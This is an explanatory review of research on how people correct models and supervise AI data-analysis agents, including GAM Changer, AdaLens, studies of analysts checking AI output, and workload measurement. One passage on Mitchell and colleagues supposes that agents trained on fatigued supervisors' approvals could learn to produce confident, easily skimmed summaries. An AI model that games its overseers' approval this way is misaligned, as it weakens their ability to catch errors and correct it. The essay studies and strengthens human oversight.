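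GAM Changer applies the idea to generalized additive models, which add up one curve or entry per input, much as the invented pneumonia model does. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents it as a way for data scientists and experts such as doctors to bring a model into line with their knowledge and values. The earlier paper, *GAM Changer* (2021), describes how the tool guards against harmful edits by giving users continuous feedback and making every edit visible and reversible. At that point the developers had worked through a usage scenario and were still planning a study with data scientists. They also called for research on how to audit and regulate model editing, since people can also use such a tool to damage a model.

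Reversible edits are useful, but continuous feedback is only as reliable as the data behind it. For the asthma edit, feedback based on the hospital's own records would discourage a sensible correction.

### How often people close the loop

Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten years of papers from IEEE VIS, the main conference on visualization, in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. Their abstract mentions over 200 papers, of which they analyzed 184. Six people classified the papers in 24 categories. On 41 papers that two of them classified independently, they agreed 94 percent of the time.

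| What the paper reports | Share of 184 papers |
|---|---|
| Changes made through the system | 60.3% |
| Changes made outside it, for example in code | 12.5% |
| Only changes that a user might make | 12.0% |
| No changes | 15.2% |

The last two rows show that in 27.2 percent of the papers, nobody acted on what the display showed. Xing and colleagues also found that the systems mostly support late and minor corrections. Of 118 workflows in which people steered the development of a model, 95 displayed evaluation results and only 33 displayed anything from data preparation, where the asthma problem began. People most often adjusted hyperparameters, the settings that control how the model learns. They did this in 39 workflows and edited the data in 20. Only about 15 papers described systems that let users save, restore or manage earlier runs, and without these features a bad correction is hard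 to undo.

Since 2022, many systems have let people type instructions to a language model as well as click and drag. These corrections change the user's request but not the model, so the user has to repeat or save them for the next task.

The data in Xing and colleagues' review can't support their claim that it provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. The coders recorded whether a paper reported an action, so a doctor's edit that ruined a model would count the same as one that repaired it. They had also excluded papers without human interaction, which raises the share of papers that report actions. Xing and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that charts preserve more information than a few summary statistics and take far less effort to read than the raw data. This is plausible, but a count of actions doesn't test it.

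An earlier review, *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023), looked for evidence of benefit in 52 papers about systems meant to let experts improve a model. All 52 relied on case studies, in which someone uses the tool and reports what they learned. Only 8 measured how well users performed. In 27 papers someone made a change: an expert in 15 of them, and the researchers, in their own examples, in the other 12. Only 19 papers described or measured the effect on the model.

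In several papers, the experts who evaluated a system had also helped to design it. Many of the papers also used familiar datasets, so a tool could succeed by showing patterns that everyone in the field already knew. Subramonyam and Hullman point out that a successful case study shows that a tool can help at least once, but that showing it helps on average would require comparing many cases with what experts do without it. Their sample ends in 2022, and later papers may be better. Together, the two reviews show that people often change models through displays, but not how often the models improve.

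### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also make a model worse by agreeing with it. Suppose that, by chance, three of the four patients aged 57 in the pneumonia records died, so the curve for age has a spike at 57. A doctor sees the spike, thinks of a plausible reason for it and tells the software that it is real. If the software treats her answer as new evidence, it counts the same three deaths twice. The model then overfits, meaning it matches chance patterns in its training data and predicts new cases less well.

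Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, tested a remedy with 48 students and researchers and analyzed the results from 45. Their model predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews of kitchen products. It had only 500 reviews to learn from and 824 words and phrases to consider. To supplement this data, participants used sliders to score 70 of the words and phrases from 0 to 1 for their relevance to the star rating. The sliders started at 0 for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates from the training data for the other 22.

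The remedy assumes that people combine what they see with what they know in the way that probability theory prescribes. In terms of odds (a probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1), this gives

odds from the person's own knowledge = odds she reports ÷ odds the display showed her

The software then updates the model with only the person's own part. Suppose the display shows that a word is 80 percent likely to be relevant:

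| Person's answer | Model's new estimate if it treats the answer as independent | New estimate with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |

In the first row, the person only agrees with the display, yet without the correction the model becomes much more confident. The result in the last row may be worse. The person lowers the estimate from 80 to 50 percent, but this has no effect because the model treats 50 percent as no opinion.

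The researchers then measured the average squared error on 4,649 other reviews. It was 1.835 without help from people, 1.749 with ratings from people whose sliders started at 0, and 1.744 with ratings from people who saw the model's estimates. The correction reduced the error in the last group to 1.705, and the predictions improved for all 22 participants.

So people's knowledge helped, and seeing the model's estimates did no visible harm compared with not seeing them. Double counting did limit the improvement, since correcting for it increased the total gain from 0.091 to 0.130. The estimates also seemed to influence people. The average correlation between their answers and the estimates was 0.46 when they saw the estimates and 0.33 when they didn't. The formula assumes that people are rational, but Daee and colleagues acknowledge that they often aren't. For example, people may stay close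 to a slider's starting position simply because it is there.

The same problem affects the data that developers set aside to check a model. If a doctor keeps adjusting a curve while watching the accuracy on those cases, she is in effect training the model on them. An editing tool with live feedback therefore needs another set of cases that nobody looks at until the editing is over.

### How the ability to make corrections affects use and trust

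People also feel differently about a system when they can correct it, even if the system gets no better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

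In a second study with 816 people, being able to adjust the model's forecasts made people more likely to choose it, but the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent for 5 percentiles and 68 percent for 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, and people given this option used only 1.33 of the 2 on average.

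People who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse. If a hospital added a similar slider to a model that performed worse than its doctors, it could expect them to use the model more and make worse decisions.

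*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers showed 153 people 90 photos in three rounds. They had drawn boxes around the faces by hand, with errors in 18 of the photos, and presented the boxes as a system's detections. All participants judged whether each result was right. One group also corrected the boxes and was told that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. Whatever the participants did, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent, fell from 90 to 70 or stayed at 80.

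People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections. The effect on trust was fairly small, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

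A follow-up study makes the loss of trust look less certain. In the 2020 study, the people who made corrections were also the only ones who believed that the system was learning, so either could have caused the effect. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two with 107 participants, some carried over from the earlier study. In the detailed results, neither making corrections nor believing that the system learned from them significantly affected trust, although the abstract reports that giving feedback lowered it. People who corrected boxes did have a worse impression of how the system changed over the rounds, even though its accuracy stayed at 80 percent.

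Two further experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history and highlighted the five words that mattered most. Some participants could change the list of words, much as in explanatory debugging. This affected neither their trust nor their estimates of accuracy. But participants in every group, including those who gave no feedback, wrongly believed that the program became more accurate over time.

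Honeycutt and colleagues think the kind of task explains the difference. Correcting a box around a face means fixing an obvious mistake, while choosing the most important words is partly a matter of opinion. They count Dietvorst and colleagues' work among the studies with more subjective tasks, which doesn't fit well because a student's rank on a test is a fact. A simpler difference is that the people predicting test ranks chose whether to use the model before seeing any of its errors on the students they were assessing, while the people correcting boxes had to look at every error and repair it.

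## How people supervise AI agents that analyse data

An AI agent decides what to analyse, writes and runs the code, and reports what it found, whereas a pneumonia model takes a patient's record and returns one number. An error at any of the agent's steps can make its answer wrong, so the person supervising it has to check the process as well as the result.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, give an example of how small an error in an AI's analysis can be. An online seller asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November customers later returned. The assistant selects the returned November orders, adds up the units and answers 5, but the seller wanted the number of different products, which is 2. The code runs without an error, both numbers look plausible, and "items" can mean either units or products. Gu and colleagues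 expect such misreadings to persist however good the models get, because people's questions are often ambiguous.

### How analysts check the work

To see how people look for such faults, Gu and colleagues showed 22 analysts at a large software company some answers from Code Interpreter, then OpenAI's data analysis assistant. The display included the assistant's explanation and code, the original data, and the intermediate tables, which the analysts could sort and filter. They couldn't ask the assistant questions. The researchers recorded 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

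In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts first read the explanation or the code to find out what the assistant had done. Once they noticed a possible problem, they often turned to the data. In one task, the assistant had listed the top-rated Nivea products but left out the brand "Nivea Men". A filter for "Nivea" looks right in the code, and the missing brand only shows up in the table's brand names. Another analyst noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films.

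Relying on the procedure can also lead people to approve a wrong answer. One analyst checking the November question used the assistant's explanation and code to work out the expected result. This expected result contained the same mistake as the assistant's answer, so the two matched and the analyst accepted the answer. The researchers saw analysts notice an issue in 34 of the 52 checks. Since 39 of the checks involved faulty work, analysts noticed nothing in at least 5 of those. They were probably more alert than usual because the session began with a practice task that contained an error.

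Analysts often found errors faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions. For a table of hotels, for example, it wrote that it assumed the column "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The assumption was wrong, and stating it gave analysts something specific to check. The researchers didn't deliberately vary whether the assistant stated its assumptions, so the tasks where it did may also have been easier.

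More recent interviews suggest that many people check less thoroughly in their daily work. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, spoke to 18 data visualization practitioners in September and October 2025. Most worked by describing a goal to a language model, looking at what came back and asking again. They mentioned these ways of checking the results, among others:

| Check | Practitioners who mentioned it (of 18) |
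|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Checking a few data points | 5 |
| Checking statistics such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing the result with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another model to check | 3 |
| Reading through the code | 2 |

Most of the practitioners said they didn't fully trust the models. But their most common check was to look for something obviously wrong, which would miss a wrong answer that looks plausible, such as 5 returned items. The counts are rough because people described their own habits and may have forgotten some. The counts also don't measure how many errors people missed.

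The tools are part of the reason. Spivak and colleagues point out that when a model makes a chart, it often returns only the picture, so there is no code to inspect, and some of the practitioners couldn't have read the code anyway. Corrections can be just as frustrating. One practitioner asked a model to shade certain states on a map, and it missed one. When the practitioner asked it to add that state, it also shaded the Eastern seaboard. On the next attempt, it removed the seaboard but added the Canadian provinces. The practitioner finished the map by hand.

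### Making the steps visible

One way to help people supervise an AI agent is to split its analysis into parts they can edit. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this approach. The stepwise version shows the assumptions and code for one step at a time. The phasewise version divides the whole task into assumptions, a plan and code. If the AI assumed that "item" meant a unit, a seller using either version could find that assumption and change it to a product.

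In an experiment with 18 people, participants reported more control with both versions than with an ordinary chat assistant, and found it easier to intervene, correct mistakes and verify results. These are self-reports, so they don't establish that people caught more errors. The approach also depends on the model listing the right assumptions. If the model doesn't identify "products" as a possible meaning of "items", its list may omit the assumption that it should count units.

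WaitGPT, by Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), draws the code as a diagram while the language model is still writing it. Each operation, such as a filter or a sum, becomes a step in the diagram, and small table symbols show how the data changes shape. The user can correct a single operation during the run. For the November question, the diagram would show a table with two rows just before the answer of 5. That mismatch is much easier to spot than the wrong function in a block of Python. The missing "Nivea Men" products would be harder to notice, because a filter that keeps too few rows looks the same in the diagram as a correct one.

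Bai, Huang and Li use the same kind of diagram in BobFlow, where the person and the agent both work on an analysis through it. They argue that chat makes intermediate steps hard to inspect, and that scripts show the steps but keep all the complexity of code.

### AdaLens and longer runs

A diagram of every operation works well for one question with a few steps. It becomes hard to follow when an agent pursues several lines of inquiry at once and uses the results to decide what to do next. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for such runs, designed with help from three researchers who use agents in their own work. One couldn't stop or change an individual task without interrupting the whole analysis. Another had to ask repeated follow-up questions to rebuild the context of a finding before the agent could pursue it.

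In AdaLens, a coordinating agent divides the question into plans and gives each plan to a worker agent. The worker writes and runs code, then summarizes the results and lists individual findings. The coordinator reads these and makes new plans. Each round is a step, and the main view shows the steps in order from left to right.

Each plan appears on the timeline as a card with a description and a status, such as "pending", "analyzing" or "failed", so the user can see what the agent intends to do and object before it has finished. When a worker finishes, its plan card turns into a summary card with a small symbol for each finding. Clicking a symbol shows the code, output and plot behind that finding.

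Larger symbols mark more important findings. The importance score combines statistical measures with a language model's judgment of how interesting the finding is. Sizing symbols this way helps people looking for discoveries, but it may distract people looking for mistakes. For example, a finding that a third of the records have no date is uninteresting, but it could undermine all the other findings on the screen.

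AdaLens also draws each data column as a line that runs through the timeline and into the plans and findings that use it. A column's label is larger in steps where more findings involve it. In the November example, the line for quantity would lead to the answer, although a count of products should depend on the product code. With the Nivea products, the lines would look the same whether the analysis was right or wrong, because both versions use the brand and rating columns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the lines don't show which rows the agent used or whether one result depends on another.

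The user steers the run by clicking on the display:

| Command | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | A summary, finding or column | The coordinator gives it more attention in later plans |
| Ignore | A summary, finding or column | The coordinator avoids it unless the main question requires it |
| Elaborate | A summary or finding | The coordinator looks for an explanation of it |
| Pause | A running plan | The worker stops and can resume later |
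| Terminate | Any unfinished plan | The worker stops for good, after finishing its current operation |

Focus, Ignore and Elaborate become written instructions to the coordinator, which takes them into account at the next step. They don't affect plans already running, so a user who sees a worker going wrong has to pause or terminate its plan. Users can also edit a paused plan or add one of their own.

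### The ambiguous tweet metric

Liu and colleagues describe how a social media analyst used the system on a table of tweets. He didn't know what one column, "hot_degree", measured, so before relying on it he asked which other columns were related to it.

Two plans appeared, one for numerical columns and one for categories and yes-or-no values. He paused both so that they wouldn't use computing budget while he read them. He then cancelled the plan for categories, because he expected numbers to explain the metric more directly, and let the other one run. According to its summary, statuses_count was the column most closely linked to hot_degree, followed by media_count and then followers_count.

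While the main run continued, he added his own plan, asking for a formula to calculate hot_degree from these three columns. The worker took logarithms of the three counts and fitted a linear regression to them. The formula's R-squared was 0.9466, so it accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in hot_degree. Finally, he asked for a report combining the results.

This is a good example of steering. He stopped work he considered unnecessary and built on a result without explaining the context again. He can also see from the formula that hot_degree seems to measure the prominence of the account more than the popularity of the tweet, which someone guessing from the name would probably have got wrong. On Twitter, these three counts normally describe the account (how much it has posted and how many followers it has).

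But a close fit doesn't prove that the people who made the dataset calculated the metric this way. Another formula could fit equally well, especially since accounts with many posts also tend to have many pictures and followers. Because he stopped the plan for categories, he didn't learn whether something like a verified badge explained part of the remaining 5 percent. The display let him make that choice quickly but didn't show whether it was a good one. To find out how the metric was calculated, he would need the dataset's documentation or new tweets to test the formula on.

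The other case study shows a different risk. A sports analyst explored tracking data from a single basketball game and noticed a finding on blocked shots between Andrew Bogut and LeBron James. He used Focus to get more on the two players, then Elaborate to ask why the blocks were more frequent in the first period than in the third, and the system produced an explanation. But two players have few such encounters in one game, so the difference could easily be chance. An analyst who uses Elaborate is asking for causes and mechanisms, which assumes there is something to explain. A command that first checks whether the pattern also appears in other games would be a useful addition.

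### What the evaluation measured

Liu and colleagues tested AdaLens with 12 students who had experience with language models and data analysis. After a 15-minute introduction, the students spent 15 minutes on set tasks with data on school performance and 10 minutes exploring freely. Nine completed the tasks with only the written instructions, and three needed extra help. AdaLens averaged a very high 87.08 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100.

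The recordings are more informative than the score. During the free exploration, 11 of the 12 students went back to earlier findings and looked at the columns or evidence behind them. Nine used Focus or Elaborate without being told to, and five of these also edited the instruction the system had written. So people use these features, at least when the features are new and a researcher is watching.

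All 12 participants thought that AdaLens would support long analyses better than a chat window, but they were comparing it with their memories of chat tools because the study had no comparison condition. The study also did not measure whether people detected errors. One student reported being able to tell immediately when the agent had gone off track, and several said that seeing the process increased their trust, confidence or sense of control. Because the runs had no known errors to check against, there is no way to tell whether that confidence was justified. Liu and colleagues call for comparative studies and longer runs.

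In a more convincing test, researchers would plant mistakes like the November one in some runs, give half the participants AdaLens and the other half a chat window, and count the mistakes found and the false alarms. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 papers on systems that combine language models with visualization and also finds gaps in how researchers evaluate them.

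### Charts that the agent can read

Supervision is easier if the person and the agent can refer to the same thing. Many AI systems look at a chart as a picture and estimate its values, according to *Beyond Pixels* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Interactive charts also have a specification, a file with the exact data and settings from which the software draws them. The paper's system lets the agent read this file, zoom in on the chart and hide some of its lines. It also records where the user clicks. In one demonstration, the user clicked on three drops in Meta's stock price and asked what had happened. The agent used the clicks to look up the exact dates and prices, then searched the web for explanations.

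These tools raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, from 77.8 to 80.6 percent on 6,706 yes-or-no questions about charts. Two larger models from another family gained less than one percentage point, and a small one got worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that for strong models the main benefit is that people can trace each claim to its evidence.

They tested this with 12 researchers, who explored 3.86 million New York taxi rides with two agents. One agent had the new tools and the other saw charts only as pictures. The participants didn't know which was which. Eleven preferred the agent with the tools. They then rated the agent they preferred from 1 to 5:

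| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It correctly identified the region I interacted with | 4.9 |
| It cited correct numbers from the chart | 4.5 |
| Visible evidence supported its claims | 4.4 |
| The interactive charts helped me verify its claims | 4.2 |
| It found patterns I had not noticed | 3.4 |

The blinding makes the preference fairly good evidence, because people couldn't favor the new system just for being new. The ratings are weaker evidence because participants rated only the agent they preferred, so the 4.2 for verification can't be compared with a score for the other agent. The gap between 4.2 and 3.4 suggests that people found the charts more useful for checking claims than they found the agent for discovering patterns, but it doesn't show how many false claims they caught.

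This check also can't catch errors in the chart itself, because the agent reads the specification of a chart it made. If it had wrongly drawn the bar for the November returns with a height of 5, the specification would contain 5 too, and the claim would match the chart even though both were wrong. Someone would have to go back to the orders to catch the error.

### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

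Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise AI agents get worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". They attribute this to both the design of current agents and the long use of automation. If they are right, better displays alone may not be enough for good supervision.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person using an agent wants it to finish her task but is also supposed to supervise it. The agent keeps asking her to approve its next action, and after enough requests she approves them without reading, which they call approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, code and reasoning traces faster than she can review them, so she relies on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers took an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do, and assumed that code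 was correct if it passed its tests.

An analyst who supervises an AI agent also gets less practice over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases in which it fails. An analyst who has not cleaned a dataset herself for two years may forget to check whether a brand appears under two names.

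Agents may also adapt to tired supervisors. If developers train agents on supervisors' approvals, and tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries make it even easier to approve results without thinking.

The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. The loss of attention is well established for other kinds of automation, and it fits the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, in which people handling several tasks became worse at noticing failures. The evidence that months of using agents reduce a person's skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on a study they describe as initial evidence, which found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite different from supervising an analysis. Mitchell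 and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and it would occur only where developers treat approval as a sign of success.

They partly agree that better tools would solve the problem, but argue that explanations help only people who still have the attention and knowledge to use them. They add that an interface cannot fix a work schedule that leaves people exhausted.

### Keeping up with the agent

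The AdaLens study gives some support to that reply. Two of the 12 students said that to steer the agent well, they had to follow its progress and understand the current state of the analysis. They had spent only 25 minutes on the tasks and free exploration.

Suppose an agent runs four workers that each finish a summary every three minutes, and checking a summary takes two minutes. In an hour the workers produce 80 summaries, which take 160 minutes to check. If a better display halves the checking time, the user still needs 80 minutes to check an hour's output, and adding enough workers would cancel the gain. The user has to slow the agent down or leave some of the summaries unchecked.

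AdaLens lets her pause individual plans, but she first has to notice that she has fallen behind. The system could instead hold back new plans once she had, say, ten unopened summaries. That would slow the analysis, and she might start opening summaries just to keep it going. Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and present related actions together for review. In the November example, the agent would ask what counts as an item but would load the file without asking.

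A display could also have users enter their own view before it shows the agent's. If the analyst who approved the 5 returned items had first written down how to count them, the mismatch might have been obvious. Another proposal is to occasionally plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the user catches them. This would test both the person and the display, and supply the measurement that the AdaLens study lacks. Employers could also track whether people spend less and less time on reviews while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

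Most of these features make a system less pleasant to use. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. A version of AdaLens that planted errors and interrupted users with questions might well score below 87 for usability, even if it helped users catch more mistakes. Developers who choose designs by usability scores would tend to remove these safeguards.

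Reducing fatigue and loss of skill requires changes outside the display. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which people took back the monitoring for ten minutes, which gives some support to regular practice. An analyst could likewise answer an occasional question without the agent, but we don't know how often she would need to do this to stay good at checking its work.

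## When visualization lowers mental workload and when it adds to it

An analyst who receives 80 summaries an hour runs out of time to check them. People can also run out of working memory, which holds information while they think about it. Most adults can keep only about four separate items there, and they lose an item within seconds if they stop attending to it. A doctor who is keeping in mind a patient's score, the admission line, the odd asthma entry and the number of free beds may forget one of them if she has to look up a color in a legend on another screen. According to *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a research review, people who get more information than they can process delay decisions or make worse ones.

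Experts get around the limit by grouping facts. A hospital manager sees old age, breathlessness and low blood oxygen as three items, while a lung specialist sees them as one familiar picture. The same display can therefore take much more effort for some users than for others.

### Three kinds of load

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to improve teaching, divides the demand on working memory into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and grows with the number of things a person has to consider together. A score that only adds points has a low intrinsic load because the doctor can read the bars one by one. The load is higher if low blood oxygen is dangerous mainly in patients over 70, because she then has to think about both inputs at once.

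Extraneous load comes from the way a display presents the material. Examples are the distant legend, a column called "hot_degree", and two charts that use different colors for the same group. Germane load is the effort that goes into building an understanding, such as working out why asthma would lower a patient's risk of dying. (Some researchers no longer count it as a separate kind and treat it as working memory spent on the intrinsic load.)

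A good display reduces extraneous load, which leaves people more capacity for the other two kinds. But a rating of total effort doesn't separate the three. A doctor may report low effort because the labels were clear, or because she read "20 percent" and didn't think about it any further.

### How the NASA-TLX works

Most of the studies below measure workload with the NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) describes the full procedure. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so a higher number means more workload on every scale.

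The person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of this kind of task. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight. Here are one doctor's invented answers after an hour with a risk display:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
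| Temporal demand | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 275 | 15 | 900 |

Her workload score is 900 ÷ 15 = 60.

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which for the same doctor and task gives 275 ÷ 6, or about 46. Some also drop the physical scale, since people at a computer hardly move, and that raises the average to 54.

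Whether the ratings are weighted can change which display looks easier. Suppose she rates a second display 60 for mental demand, 30 for physical demand, 50 for temporal demand, 40 for performance, 60 for effort and 60 for frustration. Its plain average is 50, which is higher than the first display's, so the first looks easier. With her weights, the second display scores about 55 and the first scores 60, so the second looks easier.

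Pahr and Di Bartolomeo saw a gap of this kind in real answers. They asked members of visualization research groups to do one chart-reading task, then fill in one of three versions of the questionnaire. Among those who did the full version, the average score was 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. People who did the short version, which has no pairs, averaged 50. Someone comparing 65.29 with 50 would think the task was harder for the first group, although the two groups' ratings were very similar.

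Only 20 of the 34 people who responded finished the study, 7 of them with the full version, 10 with the short one and 3 with a version that showed all the pairs on one page. So 13.48 points is a poor estimate of the usual gap. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the sample, though, and it is enough to show that scores from different versions aren't comparable. (Hart's own review of 29 studies found the short version sometimes more sensitive than the full one, sometimes less and sometimes equally so.)

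People may also misread the performance scale by assuming that a high number means they did well. If the doctor in the example marked 70 when she meant 30, her score would rise from 60 to 68. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo noticed that answers on this scale varied widely and recommend keeping the definitions on the screen.

Self-ratings can also miss effort that people don't notice or don't remember. *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention* (Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese, 2026) uses electrical signals from the brain, one of which tracks the load on working memory. That signal would be a useful check on the questionnaires, but all the display studies described here relied on ratings.

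### ReTrace and the long text

A reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before it answers, can run to thousands of words, many of them in repeated checks. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that makes these traces easier to read. A second language model sorts the trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and writes a short summary of each. The user can open a phase to see its parts, then a part to read the original text.

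The researchers tested two layouts. One fills the screen with a block for each phase, and the other arranges the phases along a timeline, where longer phases take up more space. They dropped a third layout, a network of boxes and arrows, after a trial with four experts, because in long traces the lines crossed and readers had to search for the next box, without any advantage in return.

In the main study, 18 people each worked with three traces, one in each layout and one as plain text, in a balanced order. The traces showed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 working on a sum, a question about a medieval war and a logic puzzle. Participants answered nine questions about each trace, such as what the model's strategy was, when it became confident and whether its answer was right.

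| Measure | Blocks | Timeline | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median workload (0–100) | 12.5 | 15 | 20.5 |
| Median ease (1–7, higher is easier) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Median quality of strategy summary (0–2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Found the point where the model became confident | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Only the blocks led to significantly lower workload than plain text. The timeline's median of 15 was also lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. On the separate question about ease, only the timeline did significantly better than plain text. Neither layout significantly reduced the time people took. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring the new displays, or that clicking took up the time they saved on reading.

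The workload result is also less direct than it looks, because performance was the only one of the six scales to show a significant difference by itself. The clearest change was therefore that people using the blocks felt more successful. To some extent they were, since two researchers who didn't know which display each person had used gave higher marks to the strategy summaries written by people with the blocks. The blocks display also printed the share of the trace that the model had used for checking, so people could read it off the screen. Their median error in estimating that share was 0.3 percentage points, against 14.6 with plain text.

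The study can't show whether the display helps people catch wrong answers, because nearly everyone judged the answers accurately in all three conditions. Felder and colleagues attribute this to easy questions. For example, one question was how many hair clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A participant could work out the answer, 72, without reading the trace.

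Users save much of the effort by reading summaries instead of the original text, but a summary could hide an error. In the online seller example, where the AI answered 5 instead of 2, a summary might read that the model "counted the returned items", which would be true of both the right and the wrong calculation. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the second model can misinterpret the trace, so they link every summary to the original steps. The links help only if users open them, and each step they open adds back some of the effort that the summary saved.

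### NeuroViz and a correction applied twice

NeuroViz is a teaching tool that animates how a small neural network learns. Green pulses carry signals forward through the network, red pulses carry errors back, and the connections change as the red pulses arrive. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) asked 31 graduate students to rate NeuroViz and six other tools on a modified NASA-TLX, with four of the scales, ratings from 1 to 5 and no weights.

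NeuroViz had the lowest average workload, at 1.68. TensorFlow Playground, an older tool that lets people experiment with small networks, scored 1.75, and the other five tools ranged from 2.11 to 2.38. Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that none of the differences between NeuroViz and the other tools remained significant after a strict statistical correction.

But Sharma and Rawassizadeh seem to have applied the Bonferroni correction twice. Making six comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. To compensate, the correction either divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives 0.0083, or multiplies each p-value by six and keeps the threshold at 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.) Sharma and Rawassizadeh multiplied the p-values by six and also used the threshold of 0.0083. With a single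 correction, five of the six differences are significant, all but the one with TensorFlow Playground.

Even so, these differences are weak evidence of what makes a display demanding. The students used each tool for only five to seven minutes and rated the tools from memory. The tools also explain different things. GAN Lab shows two competing networks, which are harder to understand than one small network, however good the display is. In terms of cognitive load theory, its higher rating may reflect intrinsic load, the difficulty of the material itself.

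The comparison with TensorFlow Playground is fairer, because both tools show similar networks. NeuroViz displays more, including the errors flowing backward and an equation for each neuron, yet students rated the two about equally demanding. This suggests that a tool can show extra information without adding to mental workload. But the students had no set task and could ignore whatever didn't interest them, which a doctor who has to justify a decision can't do.

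### Landing a probe with more information

In two older experiments, people had to use the additional information. Participants in both played a spacecraft commander about to land a probe on Mars. They looked at six charts of the planned landing, showing measures such as heating and acceleration over time, and first decided whether to go ahead. An AI then gave its recommendation, and they made their final decision.

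Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, showed some participants three extra screens before the charts. The screens gave the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. These participants also had to judge whether conditions were safe, and some answered a question about each screen. The AI was always right for 90 people and right 60 percent of the time for another 90.

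People who got the extra screens reported more mental demand and effort in both sets than people who had only the charts. When the AI was fallible, they also agreed with its wrong advice less often (p = 0.0006). Their average agreement with that advice fell toward 40 percent, so they still followed quite a lot of it. The two groups' ratings of trust in the AI didn't differ significantly.

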